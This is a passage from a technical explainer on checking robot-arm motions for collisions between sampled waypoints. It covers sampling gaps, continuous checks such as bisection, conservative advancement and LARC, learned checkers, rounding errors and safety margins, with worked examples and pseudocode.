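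This soon takes a lot of computation. A 1 mm margin needs samples 2 mm apart, so a chunk that moves the gripper 1.2 metres needs 600 of them. With 59 spheres on the arm, that makes about 35,000 distance calculations. A wrapper that repeats the test a thousand times a second would have less than 30 nanoseconds for each one.

### Small joint steps, large steps at the gripper

The policy in the mug example outputs changes to joint angles, so the wrapper has to convert them into distances before it can apply the rule. When one joint turns by an angle Δq (in radians), a point at distance ρ from the joint's axis moves along an arc of length ρ|Δq|. If several joints turn at once, the point moves by at most the sum:

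L = ρ₁|Δq₁| + ρ₂|Δq₂| + … + ρₙ|Δqₙ|

The distances ρ change as the arm bends, so a safe calculation uses the largest value each can take, which is usually the distance when everything beyond the joint is stretched out. In *RDT+*, Vahrenkamp, Kaiser and colleagues compute such a value automatically for each joint by adding up the greatest extents of all the links the joint moves.

Suppose the base, shoulder and elbow of the simplified arm each turn by 3 degrees, or 0.052 radians. When the arm is stretched out, the gripper is 0.95 metres from the base and shoulder axes and 0.55 metres from the elbow axis, so the bound on its movement is 49.7 + 49.7 + 28.8 mm, or about 128 mm. If the arm starts from its earlier pose behind the laptop, and the shoulder and elbow both raise the gripper, the gripper actually moves 83 mm. The bound is about 1.5 times that distance, but turning each joint by only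 3 degrees has still moved the gripper by about the width of a hand.

The elbow itself moves by at most 42 mm in the same step. One margin for the whole arm would therefore be far too large near the base. Giving each sphere its own bound avoids this:

```
for each pair of neighbouring waypoints q0, q1:
    for each sphere k on the arm and its load:
        L = 0
        for each joint j that moves sphere k:
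            L = L + reach[k][j] * |q1[j] - q0[j]|
        if clearance(k, q0) + clearance(k, q1) <= L:
            reject, or add a sample in between
```

Here `clearance` is the distance from the sphere's centre to the zone minus the sphere's radius. A turn of the wrist can swing a tray in the gripper without moving the gripper's centre. If the tray's edge is 25 cm from the wrist's axis, a 20-degree turn moves the edge 87 mm. Lee and Kim's bound for a mobile robot has the same form. They enclose the robot in a circle of radius R and, for a turn of Δθ, add RΔθ to the distance its centre travels.

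### How fine to sample, and in which order

In practice, engineers often pick a fixed step in joint angles by experiment. If the step is too small, the computer spends most of its time on collision tests, and if it is too large, the robot can pass through a thin obstacle between samples. The bound L makes this choice less arbitrary. Dividing the motion into L/s equal steps, rounded up, keeps neighbouring samples within s of each other. For a gap of at most 10 mm, the 128 mm step above must be divided into 13 smaller steps.

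In 2011, Vahrenkamp and colleagues measured how often sampled tests miss collisions when the step size is chosen by hand. They had a standard planner search for paths using sampled tests, then checked the finished paths with an exact method. In their easier task, a simulated spaceship about 63 units in extent had to fly between 500 randomly placed obstacles. With a test step of 5 units, the planner took 81 milliseconds, but only 73.3 percent of its paths were collision-free. A step of 1 unit raised this to 93.3 percent but took 417 milliseconds, and a step of 0.1 units raised it to 100 percent but took 4.65 seconds.

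In the harder task, a humanoid robot used both arms, with 14 joints, to put a straw into a bottle. With a step of 5 units, 80.0 percent of the paths were valid. Making the step a hundred times smaller raised this only to 83.3 percent and increased the planning time from 24 seconds to almost four minutes. With a step five hundred times smaller than the first, planning took more than 17 minutes, and 8.2 percent of the paths still contained a collision. Today's much faster computers would shorten the planning time but wouldn't change the share of bad paths at a given step. The straw has very little room in the neck of the bottle, so even a small step can be larger than the clearance.

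The order of the tests also matters. In experiments, it worked better to test the ends of a segment first, then the middle, then the middles of the two halves, and so on. The van der Corput sequence produces this order. To get its nth term, write n in binary, reverse the digits and put them after the binary point. For example, 1 becomes 0.1, which is 1/2. The number 2 is 10 in binary, so it becomes 0.01, which is 1/4, and 3 is 11, so it becomes 0.11, which is 3/4. The next four terms are 1/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 7/8.

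Suppose the arm is inside a zone from 40 to 60 percent of the way along a segment, and the wrapper divides the segment into sixteen parts. Testing from the start finds the collision on the eighth test, while testing the two ends and then the middle finds it on the third. If the segment is free, the wrapper has to run every test in either order. Its time budget has to cover that longest case, which limits the benefit of the second order. The second order is still useful if time runs out, because the finished tests are spread over the whole motion and the half-gap rule holds with a larger s. Testing from the start is better if the wrapper will run the free first part of a chunk, because it directly shows where the first collision is.

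### The path between waypoints

So far the path between two waypoints has been a straight line, or at least a curve of known length. The arm's actual path depends on the low-level controller, the program that turns waypoints into motor commands. Many controllers move every joint at a steady rate from one angle to the next, which produces a straight line in joint angles but a curve in space. If only the base of the simplified arm turns, the gripper follows a circle with a radius of 0.82 metres. Between waypoints 150 mm apart, it swings 3 mm outside the straight line, which the margin easily covers. Between waypoints 600 mm apart, as a planner might produce, it swings out by 57 mm, so a wrapper that tests points on the straight line is checking positions up to 57 mm away from the gripper's actual path.

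The half-gap rule holds even if the joints arrive at different times, provided that each stays between its two angles. Suppose that at some moment joint j has covered a fraction aⱼ of its change. A point on the arm is then at most Σⱼ aⱼρⱼ|Δqⱼ| from its position at the first waypoint, and at most Σⱼ (1 − aⱼ)ρⱼ|Δqⱼ| from its position at the second. The two sums add up to L, so the point is within L/2 of at least one of those positions.

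Splines, the smooth curves that controllers fit through waypoints to avoid jerks, can break that condition. Suppose the gripper moves from y = −0.08 m to y = 0.07 m in one step and should then stay there, so the next two waypoints are also at 0.07 m. A Catmull-Rom spline, a common type that sets its direction at each waypoint from the two neighbours, carries the gripper to y = 0.081 m before it returns. This overshoot is 11 mm, or about 7 percent of the preceding step. The waypoints before and after the overshoot coincide, so a wrapper that bases its margin on the gap between waypoints adds none, although the gripper travels 22 mm between them. The wrapper needs to test the curve that the controller will follow. If the wrapper does the interpolation itself and sends the controller closely spaced targets, at least the intended path is the same for both.

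### Planners that cut through walls

A policy trained on demonstrations tunnels only by accident, but trajectory optimisation does so systematically. It adjusts a list of waypoints to minimise an objective such as path length. If the collision test covers only the waypoints, one long jump through a wall passes the test and scores better than a detour.

*Continuous-Time Collision Avoidance for Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (Merkt, Ivan and Vijayakumar, 2019) demonstrates this with thin obstacles. In one test, a simulated quadrotor had to get past a wide, thin wall. When the optimiser tested only the waypoints, it finished sooner than when it tested the whole motion, but its path cut corners and went through the wall. In another test, a thin obstacle was placed beside a seven-joint Kuka arm, and the motion from one side to the other was allowed 10 to 20 waypoints. Again every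 waypoint was valid, but the arm hit the obstacle between them. Testing only the waypoints was also slower this time, taking 3.1 and 5.7 seconds with two different solvers. The paper's own method, which tests the transitions between waypoints, took 0.17 and 1.8 seconds and found a collision-free path with both solvers.

The waypoint tests led to a valid result in only one of nine combinations of task and solver, in a task where the optimiser started from a path that was already free of collisions. Some of the other eight may have failed for reasons other than tunnelling, because Merkt and colleagues also counted a result as invalid if it broke any other constraint. They discuss a larger safety margin as a remedy, but object that it has to grow with distance from the base of the arm, until the robot can no longer reach into a deep box or through a narrow gap.

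The problem persists in recent comparisons. In *Natural Functional Gradients for Smooth Trajectory Optimization*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) had several planners insert a cylinder into a cabinet with a simulated Franka arm. They converted each result into a five-second motion with 100 positions a second and tested every position. CHOMP and STOMP, two older optimisers, produced waypoints that were mostly free of collisions. But the arm sometimes had to jump from its resting pose to a first waypoint near the cabinet in a single time step, and the straight line in joint angles between those two poses went through the cabinet. With the door fully open, CHOMP succeeded in every run and STOMP in none. With the door a quarter closed, both failed every time.

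BiTRRT, a planner that connects widely spaced configurations, succeeded in 40 percent of runs with the door open and in 13.3 percent with it a quarter closed. Some of its paths collided between waypoints too. When the researchers made it check more points along each connection, planning took longer or ran out of time more often. Runs in which a planner found no path also lower the success rates, so the rates don't measure tunnelling alone.

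### What a collision rate of zero means

Learned policies have the same problem when a method steers their output with a collision penalty, because the penalty disappears once the sampled positions are outside the zone. *BayesFP* (2026) adds up penalties over points on the robot's body at the predicted waypoints. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) likewise defines a safe trajectory by its predicted states alone.

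Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies*, faced a greater risk of missing collisions because their policy supplies only one waypoint a second. They add ten evenly spaced test points between each pair of waypoints, which turns a step of 22 cm into eleven gaps of 2 cm. The gripper would then need a margin of 1 cm under the half-gap rule. Their penalty starts only at the boundary of the obstacle model, so any margin has to come from enlarging that model. They didn't test their method without the extra points, so their experiments don't show how many collisions these prevented.

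If researchers count violations only at sampled states, a count of zero means that every sample had a clearance of at least zero, so no tested point on the robot got more than s/2 inside a zone, where s is the distance it travels between samples. At 1.5 metres per second and 30 samples a second, the gripper could go up to 25 mm into a zone undetected, or pass right through anything thinner than 50 mm. If it went through a 5 mm screen in twenty runs, each crossing would have a 90 percent chance of being missed, and the chance of missing all twenty would be about 12 percent.

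Testing more finely than the planner did makes a missed collision less likely but doesn't rule one out. Merkt and colleagues validated their paths with very dense interpolation, and Park and colleagues used 100 positions a second, but both tested only samples of the motion. If the hand travels one metre in the five seconds, Park and colleagues' positions are 2 mm apart on average, and a collision shallower than a millimetre could go unnoticed. Reporting the smallest clearance is more informative than reporting zero collisions. If the smallest clearance is 12 mm at samples 15 mm apart, the tested point stayed at least 4.5 mm away throughout.

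On a real robot, an observer can watch for contact during the whole motion. Wang and colleagues counted any visible contact between an obstacle and the robot or its load, watching both directly and on video. Their method completed 105 of 140 runs without such contact, including all 20 runs of a pouring task. This count has no gaps between samples, but it covers few runs, and 20 successes out of 20 are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14 percent.

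## Checking the whole motion between the samples

A continuous check covers every moment of a motion. It uses the shape of the path, or a limit on how far the robot can move in a given time, to rule out collisions at positions the software never computes individually.

### A moving point and a box

For a point that moves in a straight line, the check is exact and takes a few divisions. Suppose the centre of the gripper moves from A to B, and let t run from 0 at A to 1 at B. Its x coordinate is A_x + t(B_x − A_x), so it reaches the two x limits of the box at

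t₁ = (x_min − A_x)/(B_x − A_x) and t₂ = (x_max − A_x)/(B_x − A_x)

Between those two values of t, the point is within the x limits. The y and z limits give two more ranges. The point is inside the box only while it is within all three pairs of limits, so the segment hits the box exactly when the three ranges share a value between 0 and 1. This is called the slab method because each pair of limits bounds a slab of space between two parallel planes.

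```
enter, leave = 0, 1
for axis in (x, y, z):
    if A[axis] == B[axis]:
        if A[axis] is outside the limits: return "free"
        continue
    t1 = (low[axis]  - A[axis]) / (B[axis] - A[axis])
    t2 = (high[axis] - A[axis]) / (B[axis] - A[axis])
    enter = max(enter, min(t1, t2))
    leave = min(leave, max(t1, t2))
return "hit" if enter <= leave else "free"
```

The gripper that cut the corner of the laptop box moved from (0.37, 0.17) to (0.47, 0.07). The line through these points is within the x limits from t = 0.3 to 3.3 and within the y limits from t = −1.3 to 0.7. The gripper's height stays at 0.25, within the z limits. The ranges overlap from t = 0.3 to 0.7, so the code reports a hit, although both ends of the motion are 30 mm clear of the box. The zone's thickness doesn't affect the check, so the code detects a crossing of a 5 mm screen as reliably as one of a 50 mm screen.

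If the gripper fills a ball of radius r, the ball sweeps out a capsule as it moves along the segment, and the wrapper has to check whether the segment comes within r of the box. Along a straight line, the distance to a convex shape never rises and then falls again, so a simple search finds the minimum distance. Growing the box by r and running the code above is quicker, but it rejects some safe motions near sharp edges, just as the grown box did for single points.

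### How far the real path can bend

The gripper seldom moves in an exactly straight line, but it can't stray far from one if its acceleration has a limit. Compare its real position with the position of an imaginary point that covers the straight segment at constant speed. The difference is zero at both waypoints, and its second derivative is at most a, the limit on the acceleration. The largest difference that satisfies both conditions is the parabola a·t(Δt − t)/2, where t is now the time since the first waypoint. It peaks halfway:

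largest bend = a·Δt²/8

With an acceleration limit of a = 10 metres per second squared and waypoints 0.1 seconds apart, the path bends at most 12.5 mm away from the straight segment between waypoints, so the wrapper can test that segment widened by 12.5 mm. At the same sampling rate, the half-gap rule needed 75 mm for a gripper moving at 1.5 metres per second. Its margin is larger because it assumes the gripper could head sideways between waypoints and come back, while the acceleration limit restricts how far the gripper can go in that time.

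The bend also shrinks with the square of the time step. At 30 samples a second, it is 1.4 mm, compared with a half-gap margin of 25 mm. At this speed and acceleration, the half-gap margin is smaller when waypoints are more than 0.6 seconds apart. For a policy with one waypoint a second, the bend formula gives 1.25 metres, which is too large to be useful. Redon, Kim and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Continuous Collision Detection for Articulated Models*, use a two-dimensional version of the formula to decide how finely to divide a curved surface into triangles.

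The limit a has to apply to the tested point in space, and a point on a turning arm accelerates even when every joint turns at a constant speed. With the joints numbered from the base, its acceleration is at most

Σⱼ ρⱼ|q̈ⱼ| + Σᵢ Σⱼ ρ_max(i,j) |q̇ᵢ||q̇ⱼ|

where q̇ is a joint's speed, q̈ its acceleration, and ρ the largest distance from the joint's axis to the point. The second sum uses, for each pair of joints, the distance for the joint farther from the base. When the base, shoulder and elbow of the simplified arm each turn by 3 degrees in 0.1 seconds at constant speed, the first sum is zero and the second comes to 1.8 metres per second squared. The gripper's path then bends by at most 2.2 mm. Half of the 128 mm bound on its travel would be 64 mm.

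The formula also covers the spline that overshot its waypoint by 11 mm, which a margin based on the gap between waypoints did not cover. The acceleration on that stretch peaks at 30 metres per second squared, so the formula allows for 37.5 mm. An engineer who assumed a limit of 10 metres per second squared would have used a smaller margin than the formula requires, and it would have covered the overshoot only by luck. The assumed limit is safe only if the low-level controller enforces it.

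### Splitting the motion only near obstacles

The wrapper can also work without an acceleration limit if it adds samples where the clearance is small. This rule, called adaptive bisection, extends Lee and Kim's condition from a single robot to any two bodies, even if both are moving.

Let d₀ and d₁ be the clearances between the bodies at the start and end of a segment. Let ℓ_A be the longest distance that any point on the first body travels, and ℓ_B the longest for the second. Then the bodies cannot touch anywhere on the segment if

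ℓ_A + ℓ_B < d₀ + d₁

To prove this, suppose a point p on the first body touches a point q on the second. The two points start at least d₀ apart, so they travel a combined distance of at least d₀ before they meet. They end at least d₁ apart, so they travel at least another d₁ afterwards, for a total of at least d₀ + d₁. But p travels at most ℓ_A and q at most ℓ_B, and by assumption ℓ_A + ℓ_B < d₀ + d₁, so the bodies never touch.

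Suppose the forearm is 60 mm from the laptop zone at one waypoint and 40 mm from it at the next. The zone stands still, so ℓ_B is zero. If no point on the forearm travels more than 90 mm between the waypoints, the segment is free, because 90 is less than 60 + 40. If the bound on the travel is 120 mm, the test is inconclusive and the wrapper computes the clearance halfway. If that clearance is 45 mm, both halves pass, because the travel in each half is at most 60 mm, which is less than both 60 + 45 and 45 + 40.

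If the clearance halfway is only 15 mm, the first half still passes, since 60 + 15 is 75. The second fails, since 15 + 40 is 55, and the wrapper splits it again:

```
def free(start, end):
    if clearance(start) <= 0 or clearance(end) <= 0:
        return False
    if travel(start, end) < clearance(start) + clearance(end):
        return True
    if travel(start, end) < smallest_step:
        return False
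    middle = halfway(start, end)
    return free(start, middle) and free(middle, end)
```

Without the `smallest_step` line, the splitting would go on forever when the arm only just touches the zone. With a smallest step of 2 mm, the code stops without clearing the motion only where the clearances at the two ends add up to less than 2 mm. Sampling the whole 120 mm at that spacing would take about 60 tests, compared with three in the first case above. The gripper that slid along the zone at a constant 40 mm passes after a single split, although the half-gap rule rejected it because its waypoints were 150 mm apart.

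The proof still holds if the software underestimates a clearance or overestimates the travel, for instance by using simple shapes around the links. Such errors cause extra splits and sometimes a false rejection, but never a false acceptance.

### Advancing by the available clearance

Conservative advancement applies the same reasoning, starting from one end of the motion. If the clearance is d and no point on the robot moves faster than v, the robot can't touch anything for a time d/v. The software jumps ahead by that time, measures the clearance again and repeats until it reaches the end of the motion or the clearance is almost zero.

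The speed limit v comes from the earlier bound on how far a point moves when the joints turn, with the angles replaced by turning speeds. *Continuous Collision Checking* (Lamiraux, 2019) also applies such a limit to two links of the same robot, by bounding how fast points on one link can move relative to the other.

Suppose the gripper heads straight for the laptop zone from 60 mm away, and the speed limit is 1.5 times its true speed. Each jump then covers two thirds of the remaining distance. The clearance falls from 60 mm to 20, 6.7, 2.2 and 0.7 mm, and if the software stops below 1 mm, it reports a possible contact after four jumps. Because this method works forward in time, it also shows how much of the motion is free, which is useful for a wrapper that runs the first part of a chunk and replaces the rest. Bisection can also check the earlier half first, but it needs more tests to locate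 the first contact closely.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Sampling-based Certified Planning with Graphs of Convex Sets*, measure the jumps in joint angles instead of time. They treat a configuration as a point in a space with one dimension per joint. A move of δ radians through that space moves any point on the robot by at most Lδ, where L = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²) and rᵢ is the farthest that any part of the robot beyond joint i can get from that joint's axis. If the clearance at a configuration is φ, every configuration within φ/L of it is therefore free of collisions. For the simplified arm, L is 1.45 metres per radian, so a clearance of 60 mm gives a collision-free ball with a radius of 0.041 radians, or 2.4 degrees. The software places such balls one after another along a segment until they cover it.

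They needed these certificates because a popular family of planners relies on a library of regions in joint space that are supposed to contain no collisions. The program that builds the regions accepts one when a batch of random samples from it is collision-free, which leaves thin slivers at the edges where collisions occur. In a library for two arms with 14 joints in total, 3.2 percent of the samples taken where regions meet were in collision. The planner looks for the shortest path, which often runs through a sliver. In 18 of 29 pick-and-place tasks, it sent the arms through the shelves, by up to 91 mm, and reported success every time.

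Xie and Alanwar's own planner certifies each path before returning it. On the same 29 tasks, it returned certified paths for 15 and refused the other 14. The earlier planner's paths failed the certificate in 21 tasks. Dense sampling confirmed collisions in 18 of these, and the other three had extremely thin margins. For 13 of the 14 refused tasks, other planners found paths that passed the same certificate, so the refusals were only partly due to the certificate, and a better search would have helped. The researchers also tested RRT-Connect, a standard planner that samples its paths every 0.03 radians. It found a path for every task, but after the usual smoothing only 45 percent of its runs passed the certificate.

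Certifying one path took about 200 clearance measurements at 2.3 milliseconds each, or nearly half a second. That is far too slow for a wrapper that repeats its test a thousand times a second, although this scene is much larger than the mug arm's, with 903 pairs of bodies to measure. The researchers also used an L of 6.0, although the reaches on their model give about 3.4. The smaller value would make every step about three quarters longer, and the proof would still hold.

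### Enclosing everything the arm sweeps through

The swept volume of a motion is all the space that the robot's body occupies during the motion. If the swept volume doesn't touch a forbidden zone, the motion is collision-free. A ball moving in a straight line sweeps out a capsule, but an arm link also turns as it moves, which makes the exact shape very complicated. In 2004, Redon and colleagues noted that even approximate methods could take minutes to compute the swept volume of one rigid object. *Hardware-Accelerated Ray Tracing for Discrete and Continuous Collision Detection on GPUs* (Sui, Sentis and Bylard, 2024) reports that newer methods still take seconds to minutes.

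A wrapper can use any simpler shape that contains the swept volume. One candidate is the convex hull of a link at the start and end of a step, the smallest shape without dents that contains the link in both positions. Son, Jung and Kim (2025) point out in *NeuralSVCD for Efficient Swept Volume Collision Detection* that this hull is exact only if the link moves without turning. When a link turns, its points follow arcs that can bulge out of the hull. The end of the stretched-out simplified arm, 0.95 metres from the shoulder, bulges by 0.3 mm when the shoulder turns 3 degrees and by 32 mm when it turns 30. Widening the hull by a·Δt²/8, the bound from the bend formula, makes it contain the whole swept volume, because the straight line between each point's start and end positions lies in the hull and the point's real path stays within that distance of the line.

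Interval arithmetic gives another enclosure by replacing each changing number with a range that is sure to contain it, and calculating with those ranges. Suppose the gripper of the simplified arm is 0.823 metres from the vertical axis through the base, and the base turns from 15 to 18 degrees. The cosine then lies between 0.951 and 0.966 and the sine between 0.259 and 0.309, so x is between 0.782 and 0.795 and y between 0.213 and 0.254. The gripper stays in that box throughout the turn, however fast the base turns.

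The box is larger than necessary because the calculation treats the sine and cosine as if they could vary independently, although the gripper stays on a circle. Two corners of the box are 12 mm off that circle, one inside it and one outside. For an arm with several joints, the software multiplies one matrix of ranges by the next, and the excess grows with every multiplication.

Redon and colleagues calculate such boxes for the two ends of each link, draw one box around both and enlarge it by the link's radius. This takes one or two microseconds and rules out most links far from any obstacle. Their software then examines the remaining links with more precise methods. For a six-joint arm moving among pipes without a collision, the whole check took 6 to 23 milliseconds on a 2004 computer, depending on how far the joints turned. They tighten the boxes by dividing the time interval into shorter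 ones.

*Certifying Bimanual RRT Motion Plans in a Second* (2023) uses algebra to avoid loose enclosures. The method looks for a plane that moves with time and always keeps a link on one side and the obstacle on the other. If the distance to the plane is a polynomial in t, writing it as a sum of squares plus a positive number proves that it is always positive. For example, t² − 2t + 1.5 equals (t − 1)² + 0.5, so it is positive at every t, and this is proved without checking individual values. A motion with a collision can never receive such a certificate. According to the paper, methods based on motion bounds fail in tight spaces if the bounds are too loose, and tight spaces are where a certificate matters most. In its shelf example, two motions differ by at most 20 mm, and only one is collision-free.

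These checks test one proposed motion at a time. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) also describes methods that calculate in advance all the states a robot could reach while following any plan from a given family, which reduces the computation needed while the robot is moving.

### LARC, step by step

*LARC* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines a capsule around each link, a speed limit and bisection to check a trajectory that another program has already planned. A wrapper has to do the same with a learned policy's output. The method needs joint positions and speeds at the waypoints, which it joins with cubic curves.

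For a time interval of length 2h, the check consists of four steps:

1. Find the highest speed ω̄ⱼ that each joint reaches during the interval. The speed along a cubic curve is a quadratic function of time, so the software only has to look at the ends of each piece and at the moment when the acceleration is zero.
2. Place a capsule around each link where the link is at the middle of the interval.
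3. Enlarge the capsule by b = h(a₁ω̄₁ + a₂ω̄₂ + … + aₙω̄ₙ), where aⱼ is the largest distance from the axis of joint j to any point on the capsule. The sum covers only the joints between the base and that link.
4. Measure the distance from each enlarged capsule to the obstacles. The interval passes if every distance exceeds the required margin ρ, which the researchers set at 10 mm.

The software first tests the whole trajectory as one interval. If that interval passes, the check ends. If it fails, the software splits it in half, tests each half, and splits any half that fails in the same way. It can do this up to nine times, which would divide the trajectory into 512 equal intervals. If any interval fails at the last level, the software does not certify the trajectory.

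Every moment in an interval is at most h from the midpoint, and no point on the link can travel farther than b in that time. The enlarged capsule therefore contains the link throughout the interval, so if the capsule stays clear of the obstacles, the link does too.

For the simplified arm, with all three joints turning 3 degrees every tenth of a second, the gripper's speed limit is 1.28 metres per second. Over a chunk of 0.8 seconds, h is 0.4 seconds and b is 513 mm, so the first test passes only if the gripper has more than half a metre of free space around it. Each split halves b, which falls to 257, 128, 64 and 32 mm over the first four splits and to 1 mm by the ninth. If the gripper passes 45 mm from the laptop zone, four splits are enough, because the 32 mm enlargement plus the 10 mm margin comes to 42 mm.

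Feng and colleagues tested this on 160 simulated trajectories of a six-joint arm, with obstacles such as a window and a shelf. Half of the trajectories came from a standard planner, and the other half went directly from start to goal regardless of obstacles. LARC certified 112. A check that always used 512 equal intervals certified the same 112 but needed four times as many interval tests, and LARC's selective splitting was about 10 times faster at the median. A check with 16 equal intervals certified only 70. In the scene without nearby obstacles, LARC finished every trajectory after one test and was 260 times faster than the 512-interval check, but with a medium-sized window it was only three times faster.

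The researchers also tested the original robot meshes for collisions 250 times per second of motion. They found collisions in 21 trajectories, all direct, and LARC had certified none of these. This audit also samples the motion, so it could have missed a brief contact. With only 21 colliding trajectories, the fact that LARC certified none of them would be weak evidence without a proof.

LARC refused 27 of the 139 trajectories that passed the audit, or 19 percent. It refused a larger share of the planner's own paths, 22 of 80, probably because the planner had led them close around the obstacles. Some of these refusals are correct. For example, a path that passes 8 mm from a shelf is free of collisions but violates the required margin of 10 mm. The other refusals occur because the capsules are fatter than the links and because LARC adds up the worst case for every joint. More splitting reduces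 only the second error, so the researchers consider tighter shapes the best way to certify more trajectories.

The median check took 82 milliseconds in Python. The mug arm's wrapper could run the check once before each 0.8-second chunk, but the check would have to be far faster to run at every control step. The proof assumes that the obstacles are stationary boxes and that the arm follows the planned curve exactly. Feng and colleagues leave tracking error, moving obstacles and collisions of the arm with itself to future work. They ran a real arm among cardboard boxes as a demonstration, but didn't measure anything about the certificate.

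### Faster checks that can miss a collision

Adaptive bisection, conservative advancement, clearance balls, interval boxes and LARC accept a motion only after a bound has ruled out contact. If the models and limits are right, these methods can err only by rejecting a motion that is free of contact. Some faster checks use an approximation instead of a bound, so they can also accept a motion that makes contact.

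Sui and colleagues use the ray-tracing hardware in a graphics processor to check for collisions along the whole motion. Their continuous check covers the arm with 62 spheres, calculates each sphere's centre at several poses along the trajectory, and joins those centres with round tubes. It then sends rays along the edges of the obstacles' triangles. If a ray hits a tube, the check reports a collision. In a scene with more than 190,000 triangles, this method was up to nine times faster than the continuous check in cuRobo, a motion-planning library for graphics processors.

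The researchers also measured how often each method missed a collision:

| Poses per trajectory | Exact mesh tested at each pose | Spheres swept in straight lines | Spheres swept along quadratic curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.59% | 15.84% | not reported |
| 4 | 3.74% | 1.21% | 0.42% |
| 8 | 1.07% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| 16 | 0.27% | 0.00% | not reported |
| 32 | 0.13% | not reported | not reported |

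Sweeping helps a lot, but with two poses it still misses almost 16 percent. The trajectories connect widely separated configurations, so the arm's real path bends far from the straight tubes. Adding the bend margin to each sphere's radius would prevent these misses, but it would also cause more false rejections.

Another gap comes from testing only the edges of the triangles. A sphere of radius R can sink into the middle of a triangle without touching an edge. If the largest circle that fits in the triangle has radius r, smaller than R, the sphere can go R − √(R² − r²) deep. For a sphere of radius 60 mm and a circle of radius 20 mm, that is 3.4 mm. If r is at least R, there is no limit to the depth. A table top made of two big triangles is therefore the worst case, and the engineer has to divide it into small ones first. The zeros in the table show that these gaps seldom mattered in the test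 scenes, where the spheres were also larger than the arm, but the method can still miss a collision.

Learned checkers estimate the result with a neural network. Son and colleagues describe the moving object and the obstacle by points on their surfaces. For each point, one network compresses the shape of the surrounding surface into a short list of numbers. The software draws a sphere around every point and finds the moment when each pair of spheres overlaps most. A second network receives only the pairs that overlap, together with the motion at that moment, and returns a collision probability for each. The checker takes the highest of these as its result. Because the networks process only small pieces of surface, they can handle objects outside the training set of 2,556 shapes. Son and colleagues report better accuracy and speed than existing methods based on meshes and on spheres.

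This design can fail in three ways. If the spheres don't cover the whole surface, the software can discard a colliding pair before the network checks it. The moment of greatest overlap between two spheres may not be the moment when the real surfaces meet. The network can also be wrong about a pair it has not seen before. Lowering the probability at which the wrapper rejects a motion would reduce missed collisions and increase false rejections, but the network's output would still be an estimate and couldn't prove that a motion is collision-free.

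A network trained on underestimated distances can still return a distance that is too large. *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) trains a network to return the signed distance from any point to the swept volume. Its training examples come from a model that represents the robot as spheres. A formula gives the exact distance from any point outside this model's swept volume, whereas collecting millions of examples from detailed meshes would take too long. The sphere model is larger than the robot, so the training distances err on the safe side, but the network only approximates them.

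Researchers have found two ways to limit the harm from the network's errors. The first is to add a conformal buffer, which Feng and colleagues mention in connection with the planner CROWS. The developers measure the network's errors on examples it was not trained on, then enlarge its predictions enough to cover a chosen share of those errors, say 99 percent. This gives a statistical guarantee that holds only if the robot's real tasks resemble those examples. The second is to combine the network with a geometric check. The survey *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) describes a method by Joho and colleagues that alternates between a learned swept volume and a conventional collision checker to make the result more reliable.

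Combining the network with the geometric check is sound for a safety wrapper if only the geometric check can accept a motion. The network may quickly sort through a hundred candidates and discard the ones that look bad. The robot loses an option if the network discards a good candidate, but the geometric check still rejects any bad ones it keeps.

### Rounding errors

A correct formula can give a wrong answer on a computer, because computers store only a limited number of digits. Wang, Ferguson and colleagues (2020) measured this effect for triangle meshes in *A Large Scale Benchmark and an Inclusion-Based Algorithm for Continuous Collision Detection*. Two moving triangles first touch when a corner of one meets the face of the other, or when two edges meet. If every corner moves in a straight line, the time of contact is a solution of a cubic equation. That solution is usually irrational,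 so the computer has to round it, and the rounding can cause the check to miss a contact that only just happens.

They collected about 60 million such cases, most of them from simulations of soft objects, and solved each one exactly with algebra software. On the simulated cases, a widely used method that solves the cubic equation in ordinary arithmetic missed 7,501 collisions. Another method, TightCCD, missed none but raised 177,915 false alarms. Root Parity, which was meant to be exact, missed seven collisions.

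Interval arithmetic missed no collisions and raised only 73 false alarms. It calculates a range for the vector between the two features over a span of time. If that range excludes zero, the features don't touch during that span. Otherwise, the software splits the span and tries again. When the pieces become too small to split, it reports a collision, which may be a false alarm. The original version took 100 to 200 microseconds per case. Wang and colleagues reduced this to less than one microsecond, with 19 false alarms and no missed collisions. The method assumes the corners move in straight lines, so a robot arm also needs the bend margin.

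Rounding is a small problem if the wrapper requires some margin between the robot and the zone. Without a margin, a motion that just touches the zone can pass or fail depending on the last digit. Single-precision numbers, which graphics processors mostly use, have about seven digits, so for positions about a metre from the base, each rounding changes the result by roughly a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. A margin of a tenth of a millimetre should cover the accumulated error, even after a long chain of calculations. Sui and colleagues attribute a miss rate of 0.07 percent at single poses to rounding, and recommend inflating the robot slightly where such misses are unacceptable.

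## Margins for tracking error, delay and moving people

The wrapper needs a margin on top of the continuous check because the real motion differs from the planned one by far more than rounding errors. The arm can be centimetres from its planned position, and a person beside it can move half a metre before the arm stops.

### Where the errors come from

Tracking error, the distance between the arm's commanded and actual positions, tends to grow when the arm speeds up or carries a heavy load. The sum used earlier to convert joint steps into distances can also convert joint errors. If the base, shoulder and elbow of the simplified arm can each be off by 0.1 degrees, the gripper can be off by up to 4.3 mm.

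Model error comes from differences between the real arm and its software model. A link may be slightly longer than modeled, or the mug may sit crookedly in the gripper. Suppose a 3 mm margin covers these errors.

Camera error shifts the laptop's measured position. If the camera hangs 1.5 metres away and its mounting angle is wrong by 0.3 degrees, the laptop appears 8 mm from its true position. Noise in the depth reading might add 5 mm, for a total of 13 mm. Averaging many images reduces the noise but not the mounting error, which is the same in every image.

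Measurements also go out of date. If the wrapper uses a camera image that is a tenth of a second old, a stationary laptop is still where the image shows it, but a hand moving at 2 metres per second has moved 200 mm.

The arm also keeps moving while the wrapper computes. During LARC's median check of 82 milliseconds, a gripper moving at half a metre per second travels 41 mm. The margin doesn't have to include this distance, because the arm's motion during the check is already known and the wrapper can test the motion that follows. Schepp, Thumm and colleagues describe a procedure like this in *SaRA*, where the software uses each control step to test a trajectory that begins at the next one. A person's motion isn't known in advance, so the margin still has to cover how far they could move during the computation.

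### Adding the errors up

Each error shifts a point on the arm or the obstacle by at most its bound. Together they can reduce the clearance by at most their sum:

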